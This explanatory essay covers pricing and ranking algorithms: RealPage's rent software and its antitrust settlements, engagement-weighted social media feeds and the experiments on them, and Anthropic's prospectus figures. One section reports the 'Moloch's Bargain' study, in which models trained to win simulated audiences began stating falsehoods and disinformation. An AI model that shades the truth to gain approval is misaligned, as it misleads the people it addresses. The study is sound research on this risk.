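The Justice Department argued that landlords compete harder when they can't see each other's private data. Suppose a landlord has ten empty apartments and doesn't know how full the building across the street is. Cutting the rent quickly is the safe choice, because the other building may be about to do the same. If the software has data showing that the other building is full, it can recommend waiting.

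Private data could both lower rents where landlords are quietly giving discounts and raise them where apartments are scarcer than they look. Weissman's argument explains why shared data might sometimes help tenants, but not why the software needed features that limited rent cuts.

### Telling coordination from better forecasting

ProPublica reported that, according to prosecutors, one landlord told RealPage it had started raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25% within 11 months. This is weak evidence by itself, because rents may have been rising across the area, and a landlord that had been charging too little would have raised rents after adopting any better method of setting them.

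Researchers can look for signs that the software forecasts demand well or that it weakens competition. Better forecasting should make rents rise sooner in a boom and fall sooner in a slump. Weaker competition should keep rents high even in a slump and leave more apartments empty. As in the study of German petrol stations, researchers can also check whether the software helps landlords with no competitors nearby, which would point to better forecasting.

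A more demanding method is to estimate how tenants respond to rents, then calculate what each landlord would charge if it cared only about its own profit. In an invented example, buildings A and B use the same software. Building A has 100 tenants and earns $1,500 a month from each after costs. If its landlord raises the rent by $50, four tenants leave, and three of them move into empty apartments in building B, which also earns $1,500 a month per tenant after costs.

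| Monthly change in profit | Building A | Building B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra rent from the 96 tenants who stay | +$4,800 | 0 | +$4,800 |
| Tenants who leave A | −$6,000 | +$4,500 | −$1,500 |
| Total | −$1,200 | +$4,500 | +$3,300 |

A landlord would raise the rent at building A only if it also cared about the other building. If researchers find that the landlord did raise it, coordination fits the data better than independent pricing.

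Small errors can reverse this method's answer. If only three tenants would leave, building A would gain $4,850 and lose $4,500, so it would raise the rent without any coordination. Researchers therefore need good evidence of how readily tenants move, which a list of rents alone can't provide. Tenants may leave because of a higher rent, a new job or a noisy neighbour, and rents tend to rise when people have nowhere cheaper to go.

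In the private lawsuits that renters brought, each renter's share of a settlement fund depends partly on estimated overcharges of 2% to 13%, which vary by local market, according to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*. On a rent of $2,000, that would be roughly $40 to $260 a month. The landlords deny the allegations, and no court has found that they overcharged anyone by these amounts.

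### Why the law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, but not high prices themselves. A landlord can legally look at rents across the street and decide alone to charge the same, even if every other landlord does too.

This rule exists for practical reasons. Competitors have to react to each other's prices, so a judge could hardly order them to stop looking. If high prices were themselves illegal, judges would have to decide what every rent should be. Businesses can obey a ban on agreements because they know whether they have made a deal with a competitor, but they may not know whether their price is above the competitive level.

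Shared software makes the rule harder to apply. Each landlord's licence with RealPage is an agreement between a customer and its supplier. Lawyers compare this arrangement to a wheel, with the supplier as the hub and the licences as the spokes. It is difficult to show that the wheel has a rim, meaning an agreement among the landlords.

The Justice Department alleged two agreements. The first was in the licences, under which landlords agreed to give RealPage sensitive data for use in pricing their competitors' apartments as well as their own. The second was an agreement to align their pricing, which landlords entered by adopting the products and using them as RealPage had designed them. The department argued that using the software was likely to align their pricing, and that the landlords "understand this likely effect". It did not claim that every landlord had discussed rents with every other.

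The allegation about data is the stronger of the two. If RealPage's program had used only each customer's own records, many landlords could have argued that buying the same software is not price-fixing. That defence is much weaker when the program uses one competitor's information to help price another's apartments. Sharing information between competitors is not automatically illegal, though. Prosecutors usually have to show that it harms competition, so the department also alleged that RealPage and its customers had enough market power to hurt renters.

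That power varies from city to city. According to WSOC-TV, a Charlotte television station, North Carolina Attorney General Jeff Jackson alleged that landlords used RealPage to set rents for about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas.

What the landlords knew matters for the same reason. Landlords that signed RealPage's licence agreed to hand over their data, and the department says the recommendations they received drew on their competitors' data. RealPage designed the products, but landlords had places to discuss them, including steering committees, user groups and a forum called the RealPage Idea Exchange. It is therefore hard to believe that large landlords knew nothing about how the software worked, though this doesn't prove that they expected rents above the competitive level. After the settlement, RealPage's chief executive, Dirk Wakeham,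 described the aim as better outcomes for both landlords and renters.

Prosecutors contrasted the software with older cartels, which began with "a formal handshake in a clandestine meeting". Because the federal case against RealPage ended in a settlement, the court did not decide whether landlords can form an illegal agreement by licensing the software and sharing data while understanding the likely effect. Another software company could still argue that they cannot.

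### The lawsuits and the settlements

ProPublica investigated RealPage and reported in 2022 that legal experts thought the software could lead landlords to behave like a cartel. Renters soon began suing, and by early 2023 they had filed a series of class actions against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026).

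The Justice Department and a group of states followed with a suit against RealPage on 23 August 2024. On 7 January 2025 they added six large landlords as defendants, and one of them, Cortland, settled with the department the same day. The case began under the Biden administration and continued under the Trump administration.

RealPage and the Justice Department announced their settlement on 24 November 2025. The company paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. None of the ten states that had joined the federal lawsuit took part in the settlement.

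The federal cases against the landlords have ended one at a time. The dates below come mainly from the U.S. Department of Justice's case record, *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc*, and from later court filings, including the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on the apartment manager Pinnacle. Information on the states' agreement with LivCor comes from MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

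| Company | Federal settlement proposed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Cortland | 7 January 2025 | The department replied to public comments in May 2025 |
| Greystar | 8 August 2025 | The court issued its final judgment on 2 March 2026 |
| RealPage | 24 November 2025 | The judge approved it in May 2026 |
| LivCor | 23 December 2025 | The court entered a separate $7 million judgment with nine states in June 2026 |
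| Willow Bridge | 6 July 2026 | Subject to public comment and the court's approval |
| Pinnacle | 4 September 2026 | Subject to public comment and the court's approval |

Greystar, which manages over 820,000 rental units, also agreed to pay $7 million to nine states, Courthouse News reported. Separately, it agreed to pay $50 million to settle the renters' claims.

MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) describes the settlement's May 2026 approval as final in the headline but preliminary in the summary. It was almost certainly final, because preliminary approval is a step in class actions, where a judge allows lawyers to notify the people affected before deciding whether a deal is fair. In a federal antitrust settlement, the public comments first, and the judge may then enter the final judgment if it is in the public interest, as the U.S. Department of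 Justice explained when it announced the deal.

WSOC-TV reported that the judge had approved a final judgment of nearly 40 pages, and Dixon (2026) wrote in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* that the judge had "signed off" on the settlement. The MLex headline includes the states in the deal, but North Carolina's attorney general told WSOC-TV that the state's own case was still going on.

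The renters' class actions are in a different court, in Tennessee. The court gave final approval on 15 October 2026 to settlements worth about $360 million with 41 landlords and management companies. About $222 million will be left after lawyers' fees, legal expenses and payments to the people who represented the class. The cost of finding and paying renters will also come out of that amount. People who paid rent at qualifying properties between October 2018 and November 2025 can claim until 29 January 2027.

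The claims against RealPage and the remaining landlords continue, although Strupp's headline says the case "wraps". The order she quotes dismisses claims only against the defendants that settled. A further settlement may be close, since Law360's *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks* reports that the judge refused to let state attorneys general join negotiations but will consider their objections to the terms. The District of Columbia has its own case, in which two more landlords agreed to settlements worth $9.3 million, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*.

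### How the settlement changes the loop

RealPage can still sell software that recommends rents. The settlement mainly changes which data the software can use, and when.

| Part of the loop | What the department objected to | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending today's rent | The software used competitors' private data | No private data from competitors, with limited exceptions |
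| Training the model | The model learned from competitors' private data, including current leases | Private data must be at least a year old and cannot come from active leases |
| Local patterns | The software influenced rents in local markets | No models of geographic effects narrower than a state |
| Limits on rent cuts | Some features limited decreases or aligned rents | RealPage must remove or redesign them |
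| Contact with landlords | RealPage gathered sensitive data in market surveys | No such surveys, and no discussion of pricing strategies at its meetings about the software |

A court-appointed monitor will check that RealPage complies.

The ban on current private data removes the fastest path in the feedback loop. Suppose a half-empty building secretly offers new tenants a free month. Previously, the software could account for that discount when it priced the building next door. Now its daily recommendations for that building must rely on the landlord's own records and public information, such as advertised rents, so they can no longer reflect the secret discount.

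The training rule slows another route but doesn't close it. If a tenant signs a one-year lease in January 2026, RealPage could use that lease to train its model from January 2027. If earlier recommendations had pushed that rent too high, the model could still learn from it. The delay makes each cycle of the loop longer but doesn't by itself reduce the loop gain. The ban on local models probably weakens this route more, because the software has to learn from patterns across a whole state and cannot tailor those patterns to a few competing buildings.

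Many landlords can also keep using the same model. If their buildings are similar and they all give it the same public rents, its recommendations may still rise and fall together. The settlement doesn't prohibit this, as long as RealPage avoids the banned data and features.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge forbids the company to use another company's pricing software if the model was trained on competitors' private data, however old. A later clause makes an exception for any product that meets the terms of RealPage's judgment, which allows older data. Willow Bridge can therefore go back to RealPage, and it would not need the certificate of compliance that other software companies must provide. It may also set a minimum rent, provided that it chooses the figure itself and doesn't base it on competitors' private data.

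### Why critics call it weak

A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* said the settlement "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy". RealPage's statements give this view some support. The company said the settlement would formalise changes it had "already made or planned", and Weissman said in a RealPage statement that the department had been willing to "bless the legality" of those changes. The law firm Taft, in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, told landlords they could mostly continue with "business as usual".

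If RealPage was going to make the changes anyway, the settlement mainly adds a monitor and the threat of punishment if the company reverses them. It doesn't recover any of the money that RealPage or its customers made from the old software, so another company might conclude that it can try something similar and change course if prosecutors object. That approach is less attractive to landlords because they are paying about $360 million in private settlements.

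The department replies that it got the changes without a long and expensive trial. In 2026 it told the court that the settlement fully resolved the problem, despite criticism from a group that favours stronger enforcement (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). A trial could have produced tougher penalties, but the department could also have lost, and a ruling that shared software involves no agreement among landlords would have made later cases much harder.

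The critics are right that similar rents could persist under the settlement. Their claim that it changes nothing is less convincing, because the settlement ends the use of competitors' current private data, the feature that most clearly distinguished the arrangement from ordinary pricing software. The best test will be to compare rents and vacancies at buildings that used RealPage with those at similar buildings that didn't. A fall in rents alone would prove little, since new construction or a weaker local economy could also cause it.

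### State and city laws

Some states and cities have acted against rent-setting software before the courts have settled what counts as an agreement. The governors of California and New York signed laws against it in October 2025. Philadelphia and Seattle had also passed ordinances by that November, when Rico reported on the federal settlement. ProPublica listed San Francisco and Minneapolis among the cities that had moved to stop landlords from setting rents with similar algorithms. US senators have introduced a bill to ban such software nationally.

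A city can enforce a direct ban by checking whether a landlord uses a forbidden product, without having to prove that landlords agreed to raise rents. But the ban has to distinguish software that uses private data from competing landlords from software that only helps a landlord price its own apartments. If it covers only private data, it may miss programs that coordinate using public rents. A broader ban may stop landlords from using software to find out that their rents are too high.

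RealPage's federal settlement does not replace these laws, which can also apply to software companies that were not part of the case. RealPage says its products are "configurable to meet evolving legal requirements", so the same software may work differently in different places. A landlord with buildings in Philadelphia and Charlotte may have to follow different rules in each city.

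## Social media feeds, advertising and what gets published

Social media platforms are free for most users and earn money by selling advertising, so they gain when users spend longer reading. Platforms use software to predict how each user will react to a post, and choose what to show based on those predictions. Publishers, politicians and companies see which of their posts did well and write more like them, and the software then ranks those new posts.

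### How a feed ranks posts

On X, formerly Twitter, about 42 million daily users write some 400 million posts a day, but each reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. Software called a recommender system chooses what each user sees. It removes clearly illegal posts, picks candidates for each user, ranks them and adds advertisements.

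The order depends on predicted behaviour. In April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of response to each post, including reposting it, replying to it and lingering on it for at least two minutes, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) explain in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In simplified form, the system multiplies the chance of each response by a weight and adds up the results:

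score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

The weights can matter more than the predictions. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, according to Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, who cite documentation that the company published in 2023. In this invented example, a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 27:

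| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 10% | 0.5% | 0.235 |
| An insult aimed at a politician | 3% | 2% | 0.57 |

The insult appears first, although the user is less than a third as likely to like it. Many of the replies may be objections, but the formula weights them the same as replies that agree.

The predictions also affect the data used to make later predictions. People can reply only to posts they see, so a post that the system predicts will do well gets more chances to receive replies.

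### How attention becomes revenue

An automated auction fills each advertising space in a feed. If advertisers pay only when somebody clicks, the platform multiplies each bid by the predicted chance of a click and chooses the highest result, because even a high bid earns nothing if nobody clicks.

Suppose a bank bids $2.00 a click and a game company bids $0.80. The platform predicts that 1% of viewers will click the bank's advertisement and 3% will click the game's. For every thousand views, the bank's bid is worth $20 and the game's is worth $24, so the game wins. In one common design, the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up, so the game company would pay about $0.67 a click, because 30 clicks at that price come to $20.

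Advertisers can therefore pay less to win an auction by making advertisements that attract more clicks. Real auctions are more complicated, and large platforms usually also consider an advertisement's quality, which limits the reward for misleading people into clicking.

A platform's revenue depends on how many advertisements people see. A platform with 100 million users who each spend 30 minutes a day reading and see one advertisement a minute would earn $15 million a day at $5 per thousand views. One more minute of reading per user would add $500,000 a day.

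Publishers use view counts much as producers use prices, to decide where to put their effort. But the price in Hayek's tin market rises when tin becomes scarce, whereas views rise when a post suits the platform's predictions and weights. The platform can change those weights overnight, so a newspaper that suddenly loses half its readers may have lost them either because its articles got worse or because the platform changed a weight.

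### Facebook's ranking change of January 2018

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. He argued that talking to people online was better for users than passively watching videos or reading articles. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

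*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz, Wall Street Journal, 2021) used leaked internal documents to report how Facebook scored interactions. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30. Facebook also applied multipliers based on how closely the people were connected. Before those multipliers, a post with 100 likes and two substantial comments would earn 160 points, while one with 20 likes and ten such comments would earn 320.

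After Facebook changed its ranking, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to the company that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were spreading widely while other work his staff valued did poorly. European political parties told Facebook's researchers that they had shifted towards attacking their opponents. One Polish party estimated that the new ranking had moved its posts from half negative to 80% negative.

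These accounts are not independent measurements, and a party has a reason to blame Facebook for its own tactics. But the Polish estimate describes what the party published, and it is unflattering. There is also some statistical evidence that hostility attracts attention. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that posts about the opposing political side attracted more engagement on Facebook and Twitter. The evidence is correlational and does not show how far the platforms' ranking contributed.

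Facebook's data scientists warned that the change was having unhealthy effects on political and news content, and that false and hostile posts were especially common among reshared posts. They proposed removing the extra weight the system gave to posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook did this for civic and health information in 2020. According to an internal account of a meeting that year, Zuckerberg did not want to extend this to other content if it would substantially reduce the interactions the company was trying to increase.

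Facebook, now Meta, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan hostility in the United States had been growing for decades. It also said it had teams working to limit harmful content. In 2021 it announced that it would put less weight on predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts.

Meta's point about history is a good answer to the claim that Facebook created political division, but not to the narrower complaint that the ranking rewarded parties for becoming more negative. Nothing in the documents suggests that anyone at Facebook wanted Polish politics to become angrier. By 2019, though, the company's researchers had reported what the parties were telling them, and Facebook still chose to leave most of the weights in place.

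### Posts that users read but say they do not want

A platform might defend its ranking by arguing that people get what they choose to read. Milli and colleagues tested this argument on 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranked feed would have shown each person and the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

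The differences below between the ranked tweets and the latest ones are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings vary. Researchers often call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 moderate.

| Participants' rating | Difference in the ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
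| How the tweet made readers feel about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Whether readers wanted more tweets like it | +0.06 |
| Whether readers wanted more tweets like it, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Yet they rated its political tweets as less welcome than those in the unranked feed. This counts against the claim that people simply get what they want, although survey answers are also an imperfect guide, since people may prefer to say they dislike quarrels they enjoy reading.

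One drawback of ranking by what people say they want is that they may see less from their political opponents. Milli and colleagues rearranged each person's roughly 20 tweets by stated preference and found less anger and hostility. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. A platform could choose from a far larger pool of posts, which might include civil ones by opponents that people would welcome.

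Epstein and colleagues found a related mismatch on X in September and October 2024. They asked 715 Americans about their values, such as tradition, caring for others and protecting nature, and used a language model to identify the values in their feeds. They measured agreement on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. Users' own values scored 0.30 against the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 against the values that the ranking promoted, so the ranking tended to favour posts that clashed with what users said they cared about.

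The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the Republican figure was slightly positive. Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies may explain the difference. Likes and reposts matched both groups' values fairly well, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that clashed with their values. If the system treats an angry reply as a sign of interest, it will show the user more posts like the one that angered them.

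This would be a reinforcing loop, but the evidence for it is thin. The data on individual behaviour contain only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65. Epstein and colleagues say researchers still need to test the explanation by experiment.

### Performative power

A platform may show people hostile posts without changing what they think or do. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a way to measure how far it can change its users. Performative power is the largest average change that a company could cause by altering its algorithm:

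P is the greatest effect the company could have on its users' data with any one change, measured as the average distance between each user's data with and without that change.

The data can be anything the investigator cares about, such as clicks, time spent online or feelings about a political party. Suppose a new ranking makes one user feel 5 points warmer towards the opposing party and another feel 5 points colder. The average opinion stays the same, but the average distance between a user's old and new opinions is 5 points. An experiment can therefore find no average effect even though the platform has considerable power over individuals.

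Nobody can test every possible algorithm, but P is the highest value across all of them, so the effect of any single change gives a lower bound on P. Hardt and colleagues estimated such a bound from an earlier study of search advertising. Moving an advertisement from the second position to the first added 0.0048 clicks per view, or 21% of the usual number. The earlier study compared advertisements just above and below the cut-off between positions, rather than assigning positions at random.

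Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that, in a simple theoretical model, a monopoly has the most performative power, and two platforms offering perfectly interchangeable services have none. Social networks are far from interchangeable, because someone who leaves usually loses contact with people who stay.

### Experiments that changed people's feeds

In 2020 academics worked with Meta to alter the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users around the American presidential election. In an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, Nyhan and colleagues reduced how many posts people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Guess and colleagues showed some users posts in chronological order and, in another experiment, removed reshared posts. None of these changes had a detectable effect on political polarisation, as Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) note in *The Prosocial Ranking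 Challenge*.

One explanation is that feeds have little influence on political attitudes, which people form over many years. Another is that these changes were too imprecise. A chronological feed removes some angry posts but may add others, and a like-minded source may publish both insults and thoughtful arguments.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, targeted hostile content more directly. They recruited 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 election campaign. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. If a post had at least four of these, a browser extension could move it up or down the feed.

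After three days without changes, the extension altered some participants' feeds for a week. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more became 2.5 points colder than theirs. By this measure, X had a performative power of at least about 2 points over people like the participants. The margins of error were wide, though, and the true effect for the first result could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.1 points.

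Seeing fewer hostile posts also reduced participants' anger while they were reading, but the survey after the experiment found no such reduction. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. Likes, reposts and time on the platform did not change detectably. Piccardi and colleagues also found that the hostile posts attracted no more engagement than other political posts, so popularity alone may not explain why a ranking system would promote hostility. Political posts as a whole attracted more engagement than non-political ones, so a feed that ranks by engagement could still show more hostility by showing more politics.

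Stray and colleagues ran a much longer test. Between September 2024 and February 2025, they altered the desktop feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X users. Their final sample of 9,386 people included a control group and groups with five different rankings:

- One promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Another promoted those posts and also demoted insults and outrage.
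- A third replaced some political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- A fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected to interest both parties' supporters.
- The last added news from 95 credible sources with varied political leanings.

On average, the five rankings reduced an index of political hostility by 0.027 standard deviations, which is very small. The gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own. Only the ranking that also demoted outrage and the one that added news had statistically significant effects individually. People's knowledge of the news did not improve, and they reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

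The effects on use were also mixed. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. On the imaginary platform with 100 million users, a loss of 0.37 minutes per user would cost $185,000 a day, and a gain of 0.32 minutes would bring in $160,000. Whether a less hostile feed raises or lowers revenue may therefore depend on the platform.

Gauthier and colleagues (2026) switched users between the ranked and chronological feeds in another recent experiment on X, summarised by Stray and colleagues. They found mixed effects on political opinions but no effect on hostility between parties. Together with the other results, this suggests that changes to a feed can shift attitudes slightly when they target particular kinds of content, and that turning ranking off is a poor test of ranking's influence.

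### Why experiments on individuals can miss publishers' reactions

All of these experiments altered the feeds of only a small share of users, so they gave publishers no reason to write differently. For example, a political party would not change its campaign because a browser extension altered the feeds of a few thousand people.

Suppose 20% of the posts from accounts that people follow are angry, and ranking raises that share by half, so users see 30%. Publishers notice that angry posts get more views, and over the next two years they make 40% of their posts angry. With the same ranking, 60% of the posts users see are now angry.

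| | Posts published | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before publishers adapt | 20% angry | 20% angry | 30% angry |
| After publishers adapt | 40% angry | 40% angry | 60% angry |

An experimenter who gives some users a chronological feed after the change will find that ranking adds 20 percentage points. The full effect is 40 points, because publishers would have stayed at 20% without ranking. The experiment underestimates the effect because the posts in the chronological feed were also written by people trying to succeed in the ranked one.

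Milli and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own study. They add that users often discover accounts to follow in their feeds, so ranking also influences what later appears in the chronological feed. A longer experiment on individuals doesn't solve the problem. Stray and colleagues ran their experiment for six months, partly because users seem to take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, but publishers still had no reason to adjust.

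Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would have larger effects if a platform adopted them for everyone, because publishers might write more constructively and users who became less hostile might share less hostile posts. They cite experiments in which less polarised users liked and shared less polarising posts, and earlier work in which creators changed what they made in response to an algorithm. The parties' accounts of the 2018 change are consistent with this. But the six-month experiment could not estimate how large either effect would be across a whole platform. Publishers might also learn to imitate what the new ranking rewards. For instance, a politician could satisfy a classifier that looks for compassion by beginning an attack with a compassionate personal story.

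A platform could test how its ranking affects publishers by changing it for everyone in some countries and comparing what local newspapers and parties post there with what their counterparts post elsewhere. The comparison would be rough, because countries differ and elections can also affect what gets posted. But it would provide some evidence about publishers that experiments on individual users cannot, however many people take part.

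### Language models trained to win an audience

Publishers took months to adapt to Facebook's change. A company that writes posts with a language model could adapt faster by training the model on its audience's reactions. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examines how such training affects honesty. The title refers to Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, about competition that pushes everyone to sacrifice something they value.

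The experiments used two small, openly available models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different life stories, who chose between the two. In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the message most of them preferred. In the second, called text feedback, it also learned to predict what they thought of each message.

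Another model, GPT-4o, then checked new messages for deception and other harmful content. The table shows the results of text feedback. The false or misleading messages are those that misrepresented the product in the sales task or contained disinformation in the other two.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | False or misleading before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
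| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one sales example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. In a post about a bombing, it changed the reported death toll from "at least 78" to 80. The models had instructions to stay truthful. Populist language, which El and Zou also count as harmful, increased for both models.

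Percentages can make these changes sound larger than they are. Qwen's misleading sales pitches increased by 40%, but only from about 9 to 13 in every 1,024, and Qwen barely became better at selling. The paper's abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training runs, the first using the simpler method and the second using text feedback. The sales figure is a gain of 6.3 percentage points in contests won, not 6.3% more products sold.

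The results also depended on the simulated audience. When El and Zou replaced the life stories with basic facts such as age, education and income, misleading sales pitches and populist language still increased. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

A test with real people supported part of the simulation's results. Participants chose the trained Llama model's product description over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost the same rate as the simulated customers. This shows that the training made the descriptions more appealing to people, but not that the false claims caused the appeal. El and Zou did not run the same test for elections or social media.

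The simulated people also saw only the messages, so they could not discover that a claim was false. A real customer who receives a plastic watch case can return it, leave a bad review and avoid the seller next time. Such reactions would reward accuracy, at least about things customers can check. Few readers will check a death toll in a distant city, so this protection is weaker for news.

*Moloch's Bargain* warns of a "race to the bottom", but its experiment covers only the first step. Each model was trained once against other versions of its own messages. No rival responded by becoming more deceptive, and no audience became more suspicious. The results show that rewarding popularity can make models less honest even when nobody asks them to lie, but not how large this effect would become under repeated competition.

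When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job because of its political content. They found no similar barrier to training a model to sell products or attract attention on social media.

### Regulators and courts

The European Union's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including harm to elections and public debate, and explain the main factors in their rankings. They must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict someone's behaviour. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

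In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the law. The case concerned misleading verification badges, poor records of advertisements and barriers to researchers seeking public data, but not the ranking of posts. In January 2026 the Commission widened a separate investigation of X to examine its recommender system. The following month it preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive, citing features such as endless scrolling and highly personalised recommendations. TikTok rejected the finding.

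In October 2025 a judge in Amsterdam ordered Meta to make it easier for Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram to choose a feed that isn't based on profiling, and to stop the apps from undoing that choice. Meta said it would appeal.

In the United States, the First Amendment makes regulation harder. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards. The Court left open whether this protection also covers a feed whose algorithm responds only to users' behaviour.

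The European right to a feed without profiling helps people who don't want a platform to predict their behaviour. It has much less effect on what publishers produce, because a party that wants votes will keep writing for the ranked feed as long as most voters use it. The rules on researchers' access to data may matter more there. With several years of public posts, researchers could check whether parties and newspapers became more negative after a ranking change, instead of relying on leaked documents and the parties' own estimates.

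## The AI investment boom of 2025 and 2026

In the loops described so far, machine learning changed the price of something else, such as a house, a share or an apartment. In the AI investment boom, investors use prices to decide how much money to put into machine learning itself, and AI companies use their current models to help build the next ones. The loop has five steps:

1. An AI company trains a better model.
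2. Customers pay more to use it.
3. Investors raise their estimate of the company's value and buy its shares or lend to it.
4. The company spends the money on computing, mainly chips in data centres.
5. Its staff use the computing and the current model to train a better one.

### One company's accounts

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed a prospectus on 26 October 2026 to list its shares on Nasdaq. An American prospectus normally includes audited annual accounts, but half-year figures are usually unaudited. The figures below come from the Financial Express article *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*.

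| $ billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.04 | 0.39 | 4.59 | 16.29 |
| Operating loss | 0.55 | 2.98 | 8.06 | 0.69 |
| Net loss | 1.53 | 8.31 | 41.97 | 80.75 |

Anthropic's net loss grew mostly because investors thought the company was worth more. Suppose a company borrows $10 million and promises to repay the lender with a fixed number of its shares. If those shares double in value to $20 million, the company records a $10 million loss, although it has paid no cash. Charges of this kind made up $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss. The operating loss, which is a better measure of the business's performance, almost disappeared in 2026.

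Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was $11.56 billion, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, leaving about $4.7 billion for the first. Revenue therefore grew roughly 145% from the first quarter to the second, but only 45% in the third, when it reached $16.8 billion, according to a Bloomberg figure quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Mowshowitz blames the slowdown mainly on customers' disappointment with several Claude models at a time when OpenAI's newest model was impressive. Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* explains, so customers who prefer a rival can stop paying quickly.

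Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue, so customers were covering most of its running costs. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion, more than six times its total revenue since the start of 2023.

Anthropic will need that money for computing it has already agreed to buy. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, describes these commitments as a "$441 billion asterisk" on the business. Kahawatungu adds up the named contracts and gets about $637 billion, while Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion. The $637 billion equals more than nine years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

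The contracts behind these totals run for years and Anthropic can leave some of them early, so the totals are not debts. Its contract with SpaceX costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*.

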